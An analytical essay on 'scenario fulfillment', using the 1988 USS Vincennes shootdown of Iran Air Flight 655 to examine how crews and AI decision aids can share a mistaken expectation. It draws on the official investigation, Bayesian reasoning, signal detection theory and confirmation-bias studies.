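# Scenario fulfillment in air defense: when crews and AI decision aids share an expectation

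## What is scenario fulfillment, and how does an air-defense crew identify an aircraft?

Scenario fulfillment happens when a person unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit an event they already expect. US military investigators used the term to explain part of what went wrong when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), one crew member appeared to have distorted the flow of data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario." Many ships and missile batteries now have computers that classify aircraft, rank threats or recommend action, and these computers can be biased toward the same wrong answer as the people using them.

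The investigators had reason to write "appeared." The ship's data tapes did not match the crew's memories, so they asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing closed. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, quoted the medical team's explanation that when someone has no doubt what a contact is, "the mind may reject incongruent data."

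Scenario fulfillment is a narrower diagnosis than "the crew made a mistake." It requires usable data that point away from the expectation, a person who has access to them, and a sincere report by that person of something else. Someone who guesses wrong from a faint or ambiguous signal has only drawn a bad inference. Outsiders can rarely establish all three conditions without a recording. Even with the Vincennes tapes, the investigators did not rule out the simpler explanation that somebody misread a display.

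### From radar contact to a decision to fire

Crews rarely see the aircraft they are trying to identify. A pilot flying alongside could identify it in most cases, but that requires a friendly aircraft nearby and time to send it. Instead, the crew relies on a track, which is a running record the computer builds by joining repeated radar detections of an object. The track includes a number, position, course, speed, altitude and identity label.

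The label starts as an assumption. According to the Department of Defense report, crews in the Gulf in 1988 had standing guidance to mark every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy," which covered scheduled airliners as well as fighters. Crist later committed to correcting that guidance.

The ship also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Only military aircraft use Modes I, II and IV. Airliners answer in Mode III, but military aircraft can too, and US forces had observed Iranian military aircraft replying in Modes I, II and III and at times flying along commercial routes. A Mode III reply is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian. A reply in a military mode is stronger evidence that an aircraft is military, provided it came from the aircraft the operator is looking at. The investigators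 treated only Mode IV as decisive.

Airliners and fighters can fly at similar speeds. The inquiry put an Airbus's normal climbing speed at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14 fighters on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Altitude is better evidence. The investigators thought a crew would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but an airliner that has just left a coastal airport is still far below that height. Flying inside an air corridor is only weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian, because commercial routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. The crew can also listen for the aircraft's radar, whose signature may reveal its type, but a fighter pilot can leave the radar off.

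Then the crew calls the aircraft by radio, on the international distress frequency or its military counterpart. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 such challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Silence is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because the pilot may be on another frequency, or may hear a warning addressed to an "unidentified aircraft" and think it is meant for someone else. If the aircraft kept coming, local orders listed further steps, from locking on with fire-control radar to flares, searchlights and warning shots. Airliners normally carry no equipment that detects a radar lock, so a crew that locked on to one should have expected no reaction.

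Rules of engagement set the threshold for firing. Those in force in the Gulf required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A commander with no time to consult superiors could decide alone whether it had done either, and a supplementary order added, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The exception for hostile intent matters because a crew infers intent from the same course, speed, altitude and silence that left the aircraft's identity uncertain.

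Crews rely on some of these cues more than others instead of working through them like a checklist. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarizes studies of US Navy personnel who had on average three and a half years of air-defense experience at sea. The studies identified 18 cues, and participants typically used 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. The six that counted most were origin, IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to an airlane and radar emissions.

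Participants seemed to begin by guessing the type of aircraft, then check the cues associated with that type against the range of values they expected. A surprising value in one of the six main cues could change their threat rating. But the researchers found no sign that anyone dropped the original guess when the data conflicted with it. Participants interpreted the conflicting data to fit the guess, and in about 36 percent of such cases they offered an explanation for the conflict. The researchers inferred these initial guesses from behavior and did not study where they came from.

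### Who does what

On a warship, the crew does this work in the combat information center, a room that typically holds more than 20 consoles. On the Vincennes, an identification supervisor queried transponders and read the replies. A tactical information coordinator maintained the track picture that ships share by data link and announced updates on the internal voice circuits. An anti-air warfare coordinator assigned weapons to targets, and a missile system supervisor launched the missiles. A senior air-warfare officer sat next to the captain and condensed the reports into a recommendation. Only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directed the ship's other combat operations, could authorize weapons release.

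A captain therefore gets much of the evidence from spoken reports. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsing the Department of Defense report, thought this was unavoidable because nobody in combat can double-check all the data, and senior officers have to rely on their subordinates. That is surely right, but this reliance also means that one person's distorted reading of the data can be reported to the captain as fact.

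A land-based missile battery has fewer people at the consoles and leaves more of the identification to the machine. The basic unit of the US Army's Patriot system is the firing battery, normally six to a battalion according to the field manual *FM-44-15-1*. Each battery has a radar, launchers and an engagement control station, where a tactical control officer and an assistant sit at the consoles. A separate center coordinates the battalion's batteries. According to another manual, *FM 44-100-2*, the radar detects, classifies, identifies and tracks targets, while the control station monitors and controls the radar.

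Military services differ in their habits as well as their equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. It finds that the Army was biased toward the system and the Navy toward the human.

### What counts as a decision aid

A decision aid is a system that classifies, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. Aegis was barely a decision aid in 1988. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. It mostly reported measurements, and it did not show them all in one place, because its large screens could not display altitude in real time.

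Yet it also ran simple rules that the crew could switch on. One labeled certain unidentified tracks "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another raised an alert for inbound aircraft 15 to 30 miles out. Each rule is a small classifier, and anyone who reads it can see what triggered it.

Threat-rating programs combine many such rules. In the model that Liebhaber and Feher describe, each type of aircraft has a baseline rating, and each cue raises or lowers it. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8, on a scale from 1 to 7. The program's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, within the spread of the human experts. That correlation measures agreement with experts, not accuracy, but the program also rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones.

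By ranking aircraft, a decision aid can influence which ones a crew looks at without labeling any of them hostile or friendly. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues tested an algorithm that continuously rated aircraft and decluttered the less threatening ones on the screen, while 27 experienced Navy users defended against simulated threats.

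Engineers build a learned model by fitting it to labeled examples, perhaps thousands of past tracks, rather than by writing rules. Whatever separates "fighter" from "airliner" is encoded in numerical weights that an operator cannot usefully read. Language models are examples of what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report describes their abilities as "jagged," strong on some hard problems and weaker on some that look easier, such as reasoning about physical space.

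In an operations room, a language model could take in track data, intelligence summaries and the crew's messages, and recommend an action in plain sentences. A threat-rating program works from cues about the aircraft, but a language model may also receive the crew's opinion of it.

### Confirmation bias, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favor of what one already believes. It is the concept closest to scenario fulfillment, which is arguably its extreme form. A watchstander with confirmation bias might check only the cues that fit a fighter, or might read a climb correctly but decide that it doesn't matter. In scenario fulfillment, the watchstander mistakenly reports the climb as a descent.

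Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. Both start with the machine's mistake or missed alert, whereas scenario fulfillment starts with a person's expectation and can happen even while the machine is displaying the right answer.

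Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. It can look identical to scenario fulfillment from the outside, because in both cases the machine was right and the crew did something else. But a person who rejects advice has registered it. Kahn and colleagues present their Aegis case as bias against the automation. That description fits an organization that trains its people to put human judgment first. It is a poorer fit for someone who sincerely believes that the screen matches what he is saying, and urging that person to trust the system more would not help.

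### Four combinations of crew and aid

A crew and its aid each arrive at a first identification, and each can be right or wrong. That gives four cases.

| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The crew is right** | There is nothing to correct. | The crew can overrule the aid, unless automation bias gets in the way. |
| **The crew is wrong** | The aid can correct the crew, if someone reads it accurately and believes it. | If both make the same error, neither gives the other a reason to look again. |

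The usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that the person will catch the aid's errors, and the usual argument for installing an aid is that the crew may be wrong when the aid is right. Both depend on someone noticing that the crew and the aid disagree. When the crew and the aid make the same error, they agree, and the situation looks the same from the consoles as when both are right. If they make different errors, such as the crew taking an airliner for a fighter and the aid taking it for a patrol plane, the mismatch might still make someone check.

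A crew and a decision aid can make the same wrong identification by chance, but they will do so more often if they have a shared expectation, meaning that both lean toward the same identification before the evidence settles it. Often this happens because both draw on the same source, such as an intelligence warning or a default label. If both expect routine traffic rather than an attack, they could both miss an attacker. Liebhaber and Feher mention the Vincennes alongside the frigate USS Stark, whose crew failed to identify a real threat.

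## What did the crew of the USS Vincennes report, and what did their system record?

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The flight had lasted about seven minutes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his findings make up most of the Department of Defense report. His team had tapes from the ship's Aegis computers, which recorded the aircraft's position, altitude and transponder replies second by second, as well as most operators' button presses.

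The ship recorded its outside radio channels but not the internal voice circuits that crew members used to talk to one another, as Roberts points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992). Most of what we know about the reports that reached the captain therefore comes from memory. The interviews began three days after the shootdown, when the crew already knew they had hit an airliner.

### What the crew had reason to expect

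In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. In April 1988 US and Iranian forces fought in the waters where the Vincennes would later patrol, and eleven Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas on the day of the fighting. That was a recent precedent for fighters from that airfield joining a fight between ships.

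On June 25 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. The task force told the Vincennes that the move was unprecedented and described the F-14s as a threat to allied aircraft. The investigators found no record of Iranian F-14s dropping bombs. But other messages warned that Iran was adapting its aircraft to attack ships, and Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, believed an F-14 could attack one. On July 2 another American ship warned away an F-14. Intelligence reports also predicted some unusual attack over the July 4 weekend.

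The next morning Iranian gunboats fired at the ship's helicopter. At 10:13, Iranian time, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. This was the Vincennes's first combat, and the fighting was still going on when the airliner took off four minutes later. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane was also flying about 60 miles to the west, where it could have guided an attacker. Its crew answered the ship's radio challenge and promised to stay clear.

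Under these conditions, it was reasonable to expect an F-14. The expectation also specified the type of aircraft, the runway and the weekend.

### Seven minutes

The table sets the system's data beside what the crew did, said or later remembered. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | System data on Flight 655 | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy." |
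| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule. |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | The ship sends its first radio warning. |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | The supervisor announces a military transponder reply and a possible F-14. |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The ship reports an inbound F-14. One officer calls out "possible COMAIR." |
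| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | A radio warning gives the correct altitude. Several people later remember a descent. |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | The tactical information coordinator starts calling out frequent updates. |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending and turns the firing key. |

Crew members may have been saying "F-14" before anyone had evidence for it. Several people remembered hearing the compartment that handled signals intelligence report fighters early on, but the operator there denied making such a report. Fogarty still thought it had probably come from there.

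The airline schedule listed Flight 655 for 9:50, but it left at 10:17. According to Dotterway (1992), *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis written with Rogers's cooperation, the identification supervisor ruled the flight out because the aircraft was 27 minutes late. The delay was a poor reason to rule it out, since no other airliner was due to leave that airport that morning.

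At 10:21 the senior air-warfare officer told the task force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no live radar data and could not check the identification.

At about the same time, the officer in charge of the combat information center's records noticed the aircraft climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and the air-warfare officer "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The investigators recorded no follow-up, and nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. A round had just jammed in one of the ship's guns, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring its rear gun to bear on the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor.

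When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. He waited until it was about 11 miles away. By then the ship was within range of the air-to-surface missiles he feared, and his own missiles would soon become less effective. He turned the key at 10:24:05. The missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

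### How a stray reply became an F-14

The military transponder reply was probably real, but it came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor sent queries from a panel called the remote control indicator. When he selected a track, the panel began accepting replies from a small area, or gate, around the track's position. The gate did not move with the aircraft, so he had to move the gate by hand to keep querying the same aircraft.

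The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft flew toward the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield, so the panel could have displayed a reply from any military aircraft parked there while the supervisor had the airliner selected.

A signal from a parked aircraft would not normally carry that far over the sea, because the curve of the earth blocks it. But that morning, a layer of air extending up to about 485 feet was bending radio waves along the surface, an effect known as ducting. The investigators thought an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport could have sent the reply, but they never identified which.

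The supervisor saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. But the central Aegis system, which ties each reply to a track, held only a Mode III code for the airliner, 6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit. After the supervisor's announcement, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. A Mode III reply did not rule out a fighter, but the absence of a second Mode II reply was a reason to doubt that the first had come from this aircraft.

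The label soon became more definite. An operator typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screen in front of the captain. On the military distress frequency, the crew addressed warnings to an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 10:19, an "Iranian fighter" at 10:21 and an "Iranian F-14" at 10:22. On the civilian frequency, another operator was still addressing the same plane as an "unknown aircraft," and nobody seems to have noticed the discrepancy.

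General Crist wrote that entering the label in the system formed "a positive, authoritative identification." But the label only recorded the supervisor's conclusion, so anyone who checked the screen for confirmation found no new information about the aircraft.

### The descent that did not happen

Fogarty concluded that the range and altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. The coordinator thought the others were so absorbed in the gunboats that they were forgetting about the aircraft, so he reminded them at every gap on the circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end.

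Crist writes that the crew reported the aircraft descending 1,000 feet per mile and gaining speed. In fact the airliner kept climbing at a nearly constant 380 knots. Within seconds of Rogers turning the key, the Vincennes automatically sent other ships a data link update that put the aircraft at 12,500 feet.

The senior air-warfare officer could have read the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the coordinator's reports without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers relied on him in turn. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude, and he did not usually read the smaller console display himself. He decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

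Fogarty's psychological opinion, A.12, applies the term scenario fulfillment only to the tactical information coordinator. According to the opinion, the Mode II reply had convinced him and the identification supervisor that the aircraft was an F-14. The opinion also suggests why his reports carried so much weight. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside his own, leaving a less experienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator. The tactical information coordinator considered that officer weak and began to take the lead himself. Crist thought the rearrangement had removed a check on the information coming from the air-warfare consoles.

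The senior air-warfare officer seems to have remembered the aircraft reacting to a radar lock that had not happened. This may be a second case of scenario fulfillment, although the investigators did not label it as one. The officer recalled that the aircraft appeared to veer toward the Montgomery after Rogers ordered a fire-control radar lock, as an attacker might well do. But the tapes show the missile system supervisor pressing the request button more than 20 times while the anti-air warfare coordinator repeatedly failed to complete the authorization. The system assigned a radar only after Rogers had turned the key. The aircraft did not veer either, as its course stayed between 206 and 211 degrees in the warnings that the ship broadcast from 10:20 onward.

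### How far can the crew's memories be trusted?

At least four people on the Vincennes remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet before or during the engagement. The tapes contain a similar altitude, but from after the missiles hit. Fogarty concluded that one air controller was remembering the altitude from 33 seconds after impact, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Others may have made the same mistake. The ship's report that evening also put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, so crew members could have picked up the number from one another before the investigators arrived.

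The transponder codes that witnesses remembered also suggest that some of the accounts from the Vincennes had a common source. The airliner's code was 6760. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, misremembered it as 6707, 6710 or something in the 6700s. On the Vincennes, the identification supervisor and an air controller both remembered 6675, and the ship's evening report gave the same number. Independent memory errors would probably have produced different wrong codes.

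The operator who remembered the aircraft descending between 25 and 20 miles also said that the speeds he had read out on the military frequency were about 100 knots slower than those on the civilian frequency. The recordings show almost identical speeds on both. He was not necessarily lying, and Fogarty believed that the captain and the key operators sincerely thought they were engaging a hostile aircraft. But the discrepancy is a reason to be careful about treating any crew member's recollection as a record of what was on the screen.

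The tapes show what the coordinator's console would have displayed, but not whether he looked at it, what he saw if he did, or the exact words he used. Scenario fulfillment is a plausible explanation for his reports, but the investigators inferred it from the mismatch between those reports and the recorded data.

### What did USS Sides do differently?

The Sides was about 18 miles away and had much the same data. At 10:18 its tactical action officer ordered a fire-control radar lock on the aircraft. Two crew members saw the civilian-style code and judged the aircraft to be a "Haj" flight, the ships' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. They said they told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling in the room about a commercial aircraft.

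The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft to be no threat. His reasons were how far from his ship he expected it to pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. The second reason applied even if the aircraft was an F-14, because he doubted that he needed to shoot at that kind of fighter. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the P-3.

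The captains of the Sides and the Vincennes faced different problems, which limits the Sides's use as a control group. The aircraft was flying almost directly at the Vincennes, which was maneuvering in a gunfight. The Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was going to pass it. The captain of the Sides had to decide whether the aircraft threatened his own ship, which was an easier question than whether it was an airliner. He judged that it did not, which shows that the available data could be interpreted as something other than an attack. According to Rogers, whom Dotterway interviewed, nobody passed that judgment to the Vincennes.

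### Could someone have confused range with altitude?

Fogarty offered a simpler explanation for the reports of a descent. The coordinator might have called out only ranges, which his listeners mistook for altitudes, or he might have mixed up range and altitude when reading his display.

The numbers fit this explanation well. As the aircraft approached, its range fell from 15 miles to 10. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would think the aircraft was descending at exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate in Crist's account. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but its actual altitude at that range was 12,950 feet.

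If his listeners made the mistake, the coordinator may not have distorted anything at first. But he testified that he had reported a declining altitude, so he probably came to believe in the descent himself. If he swapped the numbers through a slip of the eye, scenario fulfillment could still have contributed, because a descending F-14 made sense to him and gave him no reason to check. Neither of Fogarty's versions accounts for the people who said they saw much lower altitudes on their own displays, although some may have been remembering the falling wreckage.

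### Did the crew look up the wrong aircraft?

Rogers favored another explanation, based on a reused track number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis automatically matched the two reports, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did not alert the operators that the number had changed.

At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the data link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. About a minute later, an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The system recorded that aircraft as 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

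Rogers told Dotterway that when the airliner reached 20 miles, he asked what track 4474 was doing. Someone answered that it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Dotterway argues that the crew was reading data for a US Navy A-6 attack jet, which was descending at the time.

Fogarty wrote that a track crossover "did not occur," but his reasoning covers only whether two aircraft shared track number 4131. The dispute is about whether someone asked for track 4474 and got the wrong aircraft, and the Department of Defense timeline shows that at least one operator did select 4474.

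Dotterway's statistical case is much weaker than it looks. She plotted the altitudes that crew members remembered against time and found a correlation of -0.488, a modest downward trend. She then removed recollections that were close to the taped data, which show a climb, along with a few that fitted neither pattern, and the correlation strengthened to -0.842. Removing the recollections that match a climb will leave a clearer descent whether or not there was a second aircraft.

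Her comparison of speeds is more persuasive. Two operators remembered the aircraft flying at 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the taped data, while the aircraft numbered 4474 was flying at 448. Confusing range with altitude would not explain why the remembered speeds match 4474's.

The account still does not easily explain the reports made just before the missiles were fired. The timeline shows only one operator selecting track 4474, and the number disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before the coordinator began reporting a descent. The ranges he gave also fitted the airliner, not an aircraft 110 miles away. Investigators could not recover button presses from the senior officers' consoles, so someone at one of them may have looked up the wrong track. Rogers's question and the answer he remembered cannot be checked either.

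If the A-6 played a role, I think a brief report about it most likely introduced the idea of a descent, which the coordinator and others could then have applied to the airliner. This would explain the odd speeds without requiring several people to have watched the wrong aircraft for two minutes, but it is a reconstruction from incomplete evidence.

Rogers also objected that five people at five consoles could not all have imagined the same thing. Roberts quotes a passage from his book in which the Navy's medical team calls such a shared distortion "highly implausible." This is a good argument against five separate cases of scenario fulfillment, but a weaker one against a single mistaken report that other people heard and repeated. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three other watchstanders supported the coordinator but might not have reached their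 conclusions independently. One man who said the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet was repeating what he had heard, and his console had no altitude display.

Roberts leaves the dispute open, but she shows how quickly people came to accept a tentative explanation. Fogarty had written that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role." Psychologists who had read his report then told Congress that stress had clearly contributed, and Congress funded a Navy research program on decision-making under stress.

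### Would correct information have stopped the missiles?

Aegis never identified Flight 655 as civilian, contrary to a common version of the story in which the computer identified an airliner and the crew ignored it. As Crowe pointed out, the system was not meant to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The two identity labels came from standing orders and from the crew, and both were wrong.

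The system accurately recorded that the aircraft was climbing and responding in Mode III. Fogarty concluded in opinion A.6 that if Rogers had relied only on the system's information, he "might not have engaged." Fogarty was referring to these measurements, not to a correct identification that somebody overruled. It is somewhat unclear what "the system's information" would include, since the screen also showed the F-14 label.

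Crowe did not think the errors were decisive. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile," and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. A real attacker could have used Mode III or turned its transponder off, as Iranian F-4s had done in April. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. Rogers was fighting gunboats while an unknown aircraft from a military airfield flew toward him and did not respond to his warnings, and he had only minutes to decide. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gunfight until he had proof otherwise, which he never received.

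Crist disagreed about the last step. He wrote that the final report of a rapid descent toward the ship "may have been pivotal." In his own opinions, Fogarty also described altitude as one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

Crowe's argument is strongest when applied to each mistake separately, since correcting only the transponder reply or only the altitude might have changed nothing. But Rogers received the mistakes together, and they seemed to support one another. Without them, he would have had an unidentified aircraft climbing inside an air corridor, with a Mode III reply and an officer calling out that it might be commercial. Because one expected sign of a fighter was missing, he had already let it come nine miles past the point where he had permission to fire. That suggests he was still open to evidence, but it does not show what he would have done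 with less than a minute left.

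## How does an expectation change the way people read evidence?

The crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an F-14, and people with good reasons to expect something need less evidence to believe it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the amount. In its odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a contact is hostile before the crew considers a new piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the contact is hostile than if it is not.

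Two crews can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree because they began with different expectations. Suppose a cue appears three times as often with attackers as with harmless aircraft, so its likelihood ratio is 3. In quiet waters, where one contact in a hundred is hostile, the prior odds of an attack are 1:99. The cue raises them to 3:99, or about 3 percent. If a credible warning has already made an attack as likely as not, the odds start at 1:1 and the same cue raises them to 3:1, or 75 percent.

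The error begins when the expectation changes what someone reports as evidence. Suppose an operator who expects an attack sees a cue that is three times as common with harmless aircraft, but sincerely reports one that is three times as common with attackers. A captain who started at even odds should now put the chance that the aircraft is attacking at 25 percent. He puts it at 75 percent instead, though he reasoned correctly from the report he was given. The expectation has affected his estimate twice, through his prior and through the operator's report.

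A crew can count the same expectation twice even when nobody misreads the evidence. Suppose the operator and the captain have both read an intelligence warning that puts the odds of an attack at 3:1. The operator sees a cue with a likelihood ratio of 3, correctly works out odds of 9:1, and reports that the aircraft is hostile. If the captain treats that 9:1 as fresh evidence and multiplies it by his own 3:1, he gets 27:1, or 96 percent. The right answer is 9:1, or 90 percent, because there was only one warning. The captain can combine the evidence correctly if the operator reports the cue itself, such as "Mode II, code 1100", rather than a conclusion such as "F-14", which already includes the prior.

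Crews sometimes have a good reason to discount evidence that contradicts their expectation, because an attacker might have faked it. How much they should discount it depends on how often attackers fake it. If all airliners reply in a civilian transponder mode and half of attackers do so as a disguise, an attacker is half as likely as an airliner to give a civilian reply. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the reply still favors an airliner. If every attacker used the disguise, the reply would not help distinguish the two. It would suggest an attacker only if attackers gave it more often than airliners did.

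### How much evidence is enough to call a contact hostile?

A probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers decide whether a signal is present, keeps two things apart. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell hostile contacts from harmless ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before calling a contact hostile. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, a crew should call a contact hostile when

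likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ prior odds

An expected threat raises the prior odds, and a fear of being hit raises the cost of a miss. Both lower the bar.

Suppose a crew combines all its cues into one threat score. Harmless aircraft average 0 and hostile ones average 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The crew's ability to tell the two groups apart is the same in every row of this table.

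| Prior odds of a hostile contact | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio required | Attackers missed | Harmless aircraft called hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:99 | Equal | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1:1 | Equal | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1:1 | 7.4 times as high | 0.14 | 2% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the crew calls half of all harmless aircraft hostile, sometimes when the evidence favors a harmless aircraft by seven to one. Nobody in that crew has misread anything. If the prior and the costs are right, it is even the correct policy, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who assumes that a false alarm proves bad judgment. (Calling a contact hostile is not yet firing at it, and a false alarm at that stage costs far more.)

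The crew in the top row would miss most attackers because it rarely meets one. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) pairs the Stark, a missed threat, with the Vincennes, a false alarm. The revised rules of engagement that followed the attack on the Stark lowered the criterion, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires better evidence or a crew that reads it better.

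A low criterion and a distorted report can both lead to a missile launch, so the launch alone does not show which one caused it. A captain with a low criterion may fire at an aircraft he knows is climbing. The criterion affects how he responds to the altitude, but it gives nobody a reason to report a descent.

### How did trained analysts treat evidence against their first judgment?

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, tested whether Army intelligence analysts would revise a first judgment. The analysts worked in pairs on a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 intelligence items. In each round, three items supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

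This evidence gave the analysts no reason to prefer one leading route over the other. Yet their confidence was generally high and tended to increase, whichever route they had started with. Some increase may have been justified, since nothing supported the third route. But when the analysts rated all 45 items at the end, they gave supporting evidence significantly more weight than contrary evidence. They usually recognized contrary items as contrary, but often rated them as neutral and sometimes attributed them to enemy deception.

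Civilians checking a computer's answers show a similar pattern. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI model was right most of the time, then let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. More research may not correct an error if people already favor an answer when they start looking.

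In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tried to replicate the Army study from fifteen years earlier, the only study they had found of confirmation bias in a complex analysis task. Their 24 participants worked for a large research corporation, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They were asked to explain the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. The three possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, that static electricity ignited the powder, or that the gun captain planted a device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they divided 100 points among the explanations and rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted each one.

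Participants who gave an explanation more points tended to rate the next round's evidence as more strongly in its favor. The combined correlation was 0.31, and it was weaker among the experienced analysts (0.23) than among the others (0.47).

The researchers then distinguished between accepting that an item counts against the favored explanation but giving it little weight, and reading the item as support for that explanation. Nearly all of the measurable bias was in the weight participants gave to items. They reversed an item's meaning in only 14 of 984 ratings. Thirteen of these reversals came after the first round, and 11 of those 13 concerned the explanation the participant currently favored. This may be something like scenario fulfillment, but there are far too few cases to establish a pattern. Participants also read meaning into neutral items 247 times out of 3,336, but not reliably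 in favor of their preferred explanation.

The correlation could arise even if earlier beliefs had no influence on later ratings. A participant who knows a lot about guns might find the mechanical evidence convincing in every round, so their confidence after one round would match their ratings in the next. The statistical test also treats 216 observations from 24 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

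Other attempts to find confirmation bias have had mixed results. In Peter Wason's classic task from 1960, participants learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, then propose other sequences to discover it. Someone who suspects "add two each time" will typically try 1-3-5 and be told that it fits. The actual rule is any three ascending numbers, which they can discover only by trying a sequence that breaks the rule they suspect. Cheikes and colleagues cite later studies that failed to find the bias, or managed to reduce it, in this task and two other standard ones. The bias is therefore not a fixed feature of human judgment, and an air defense crew will not necessarily show it.

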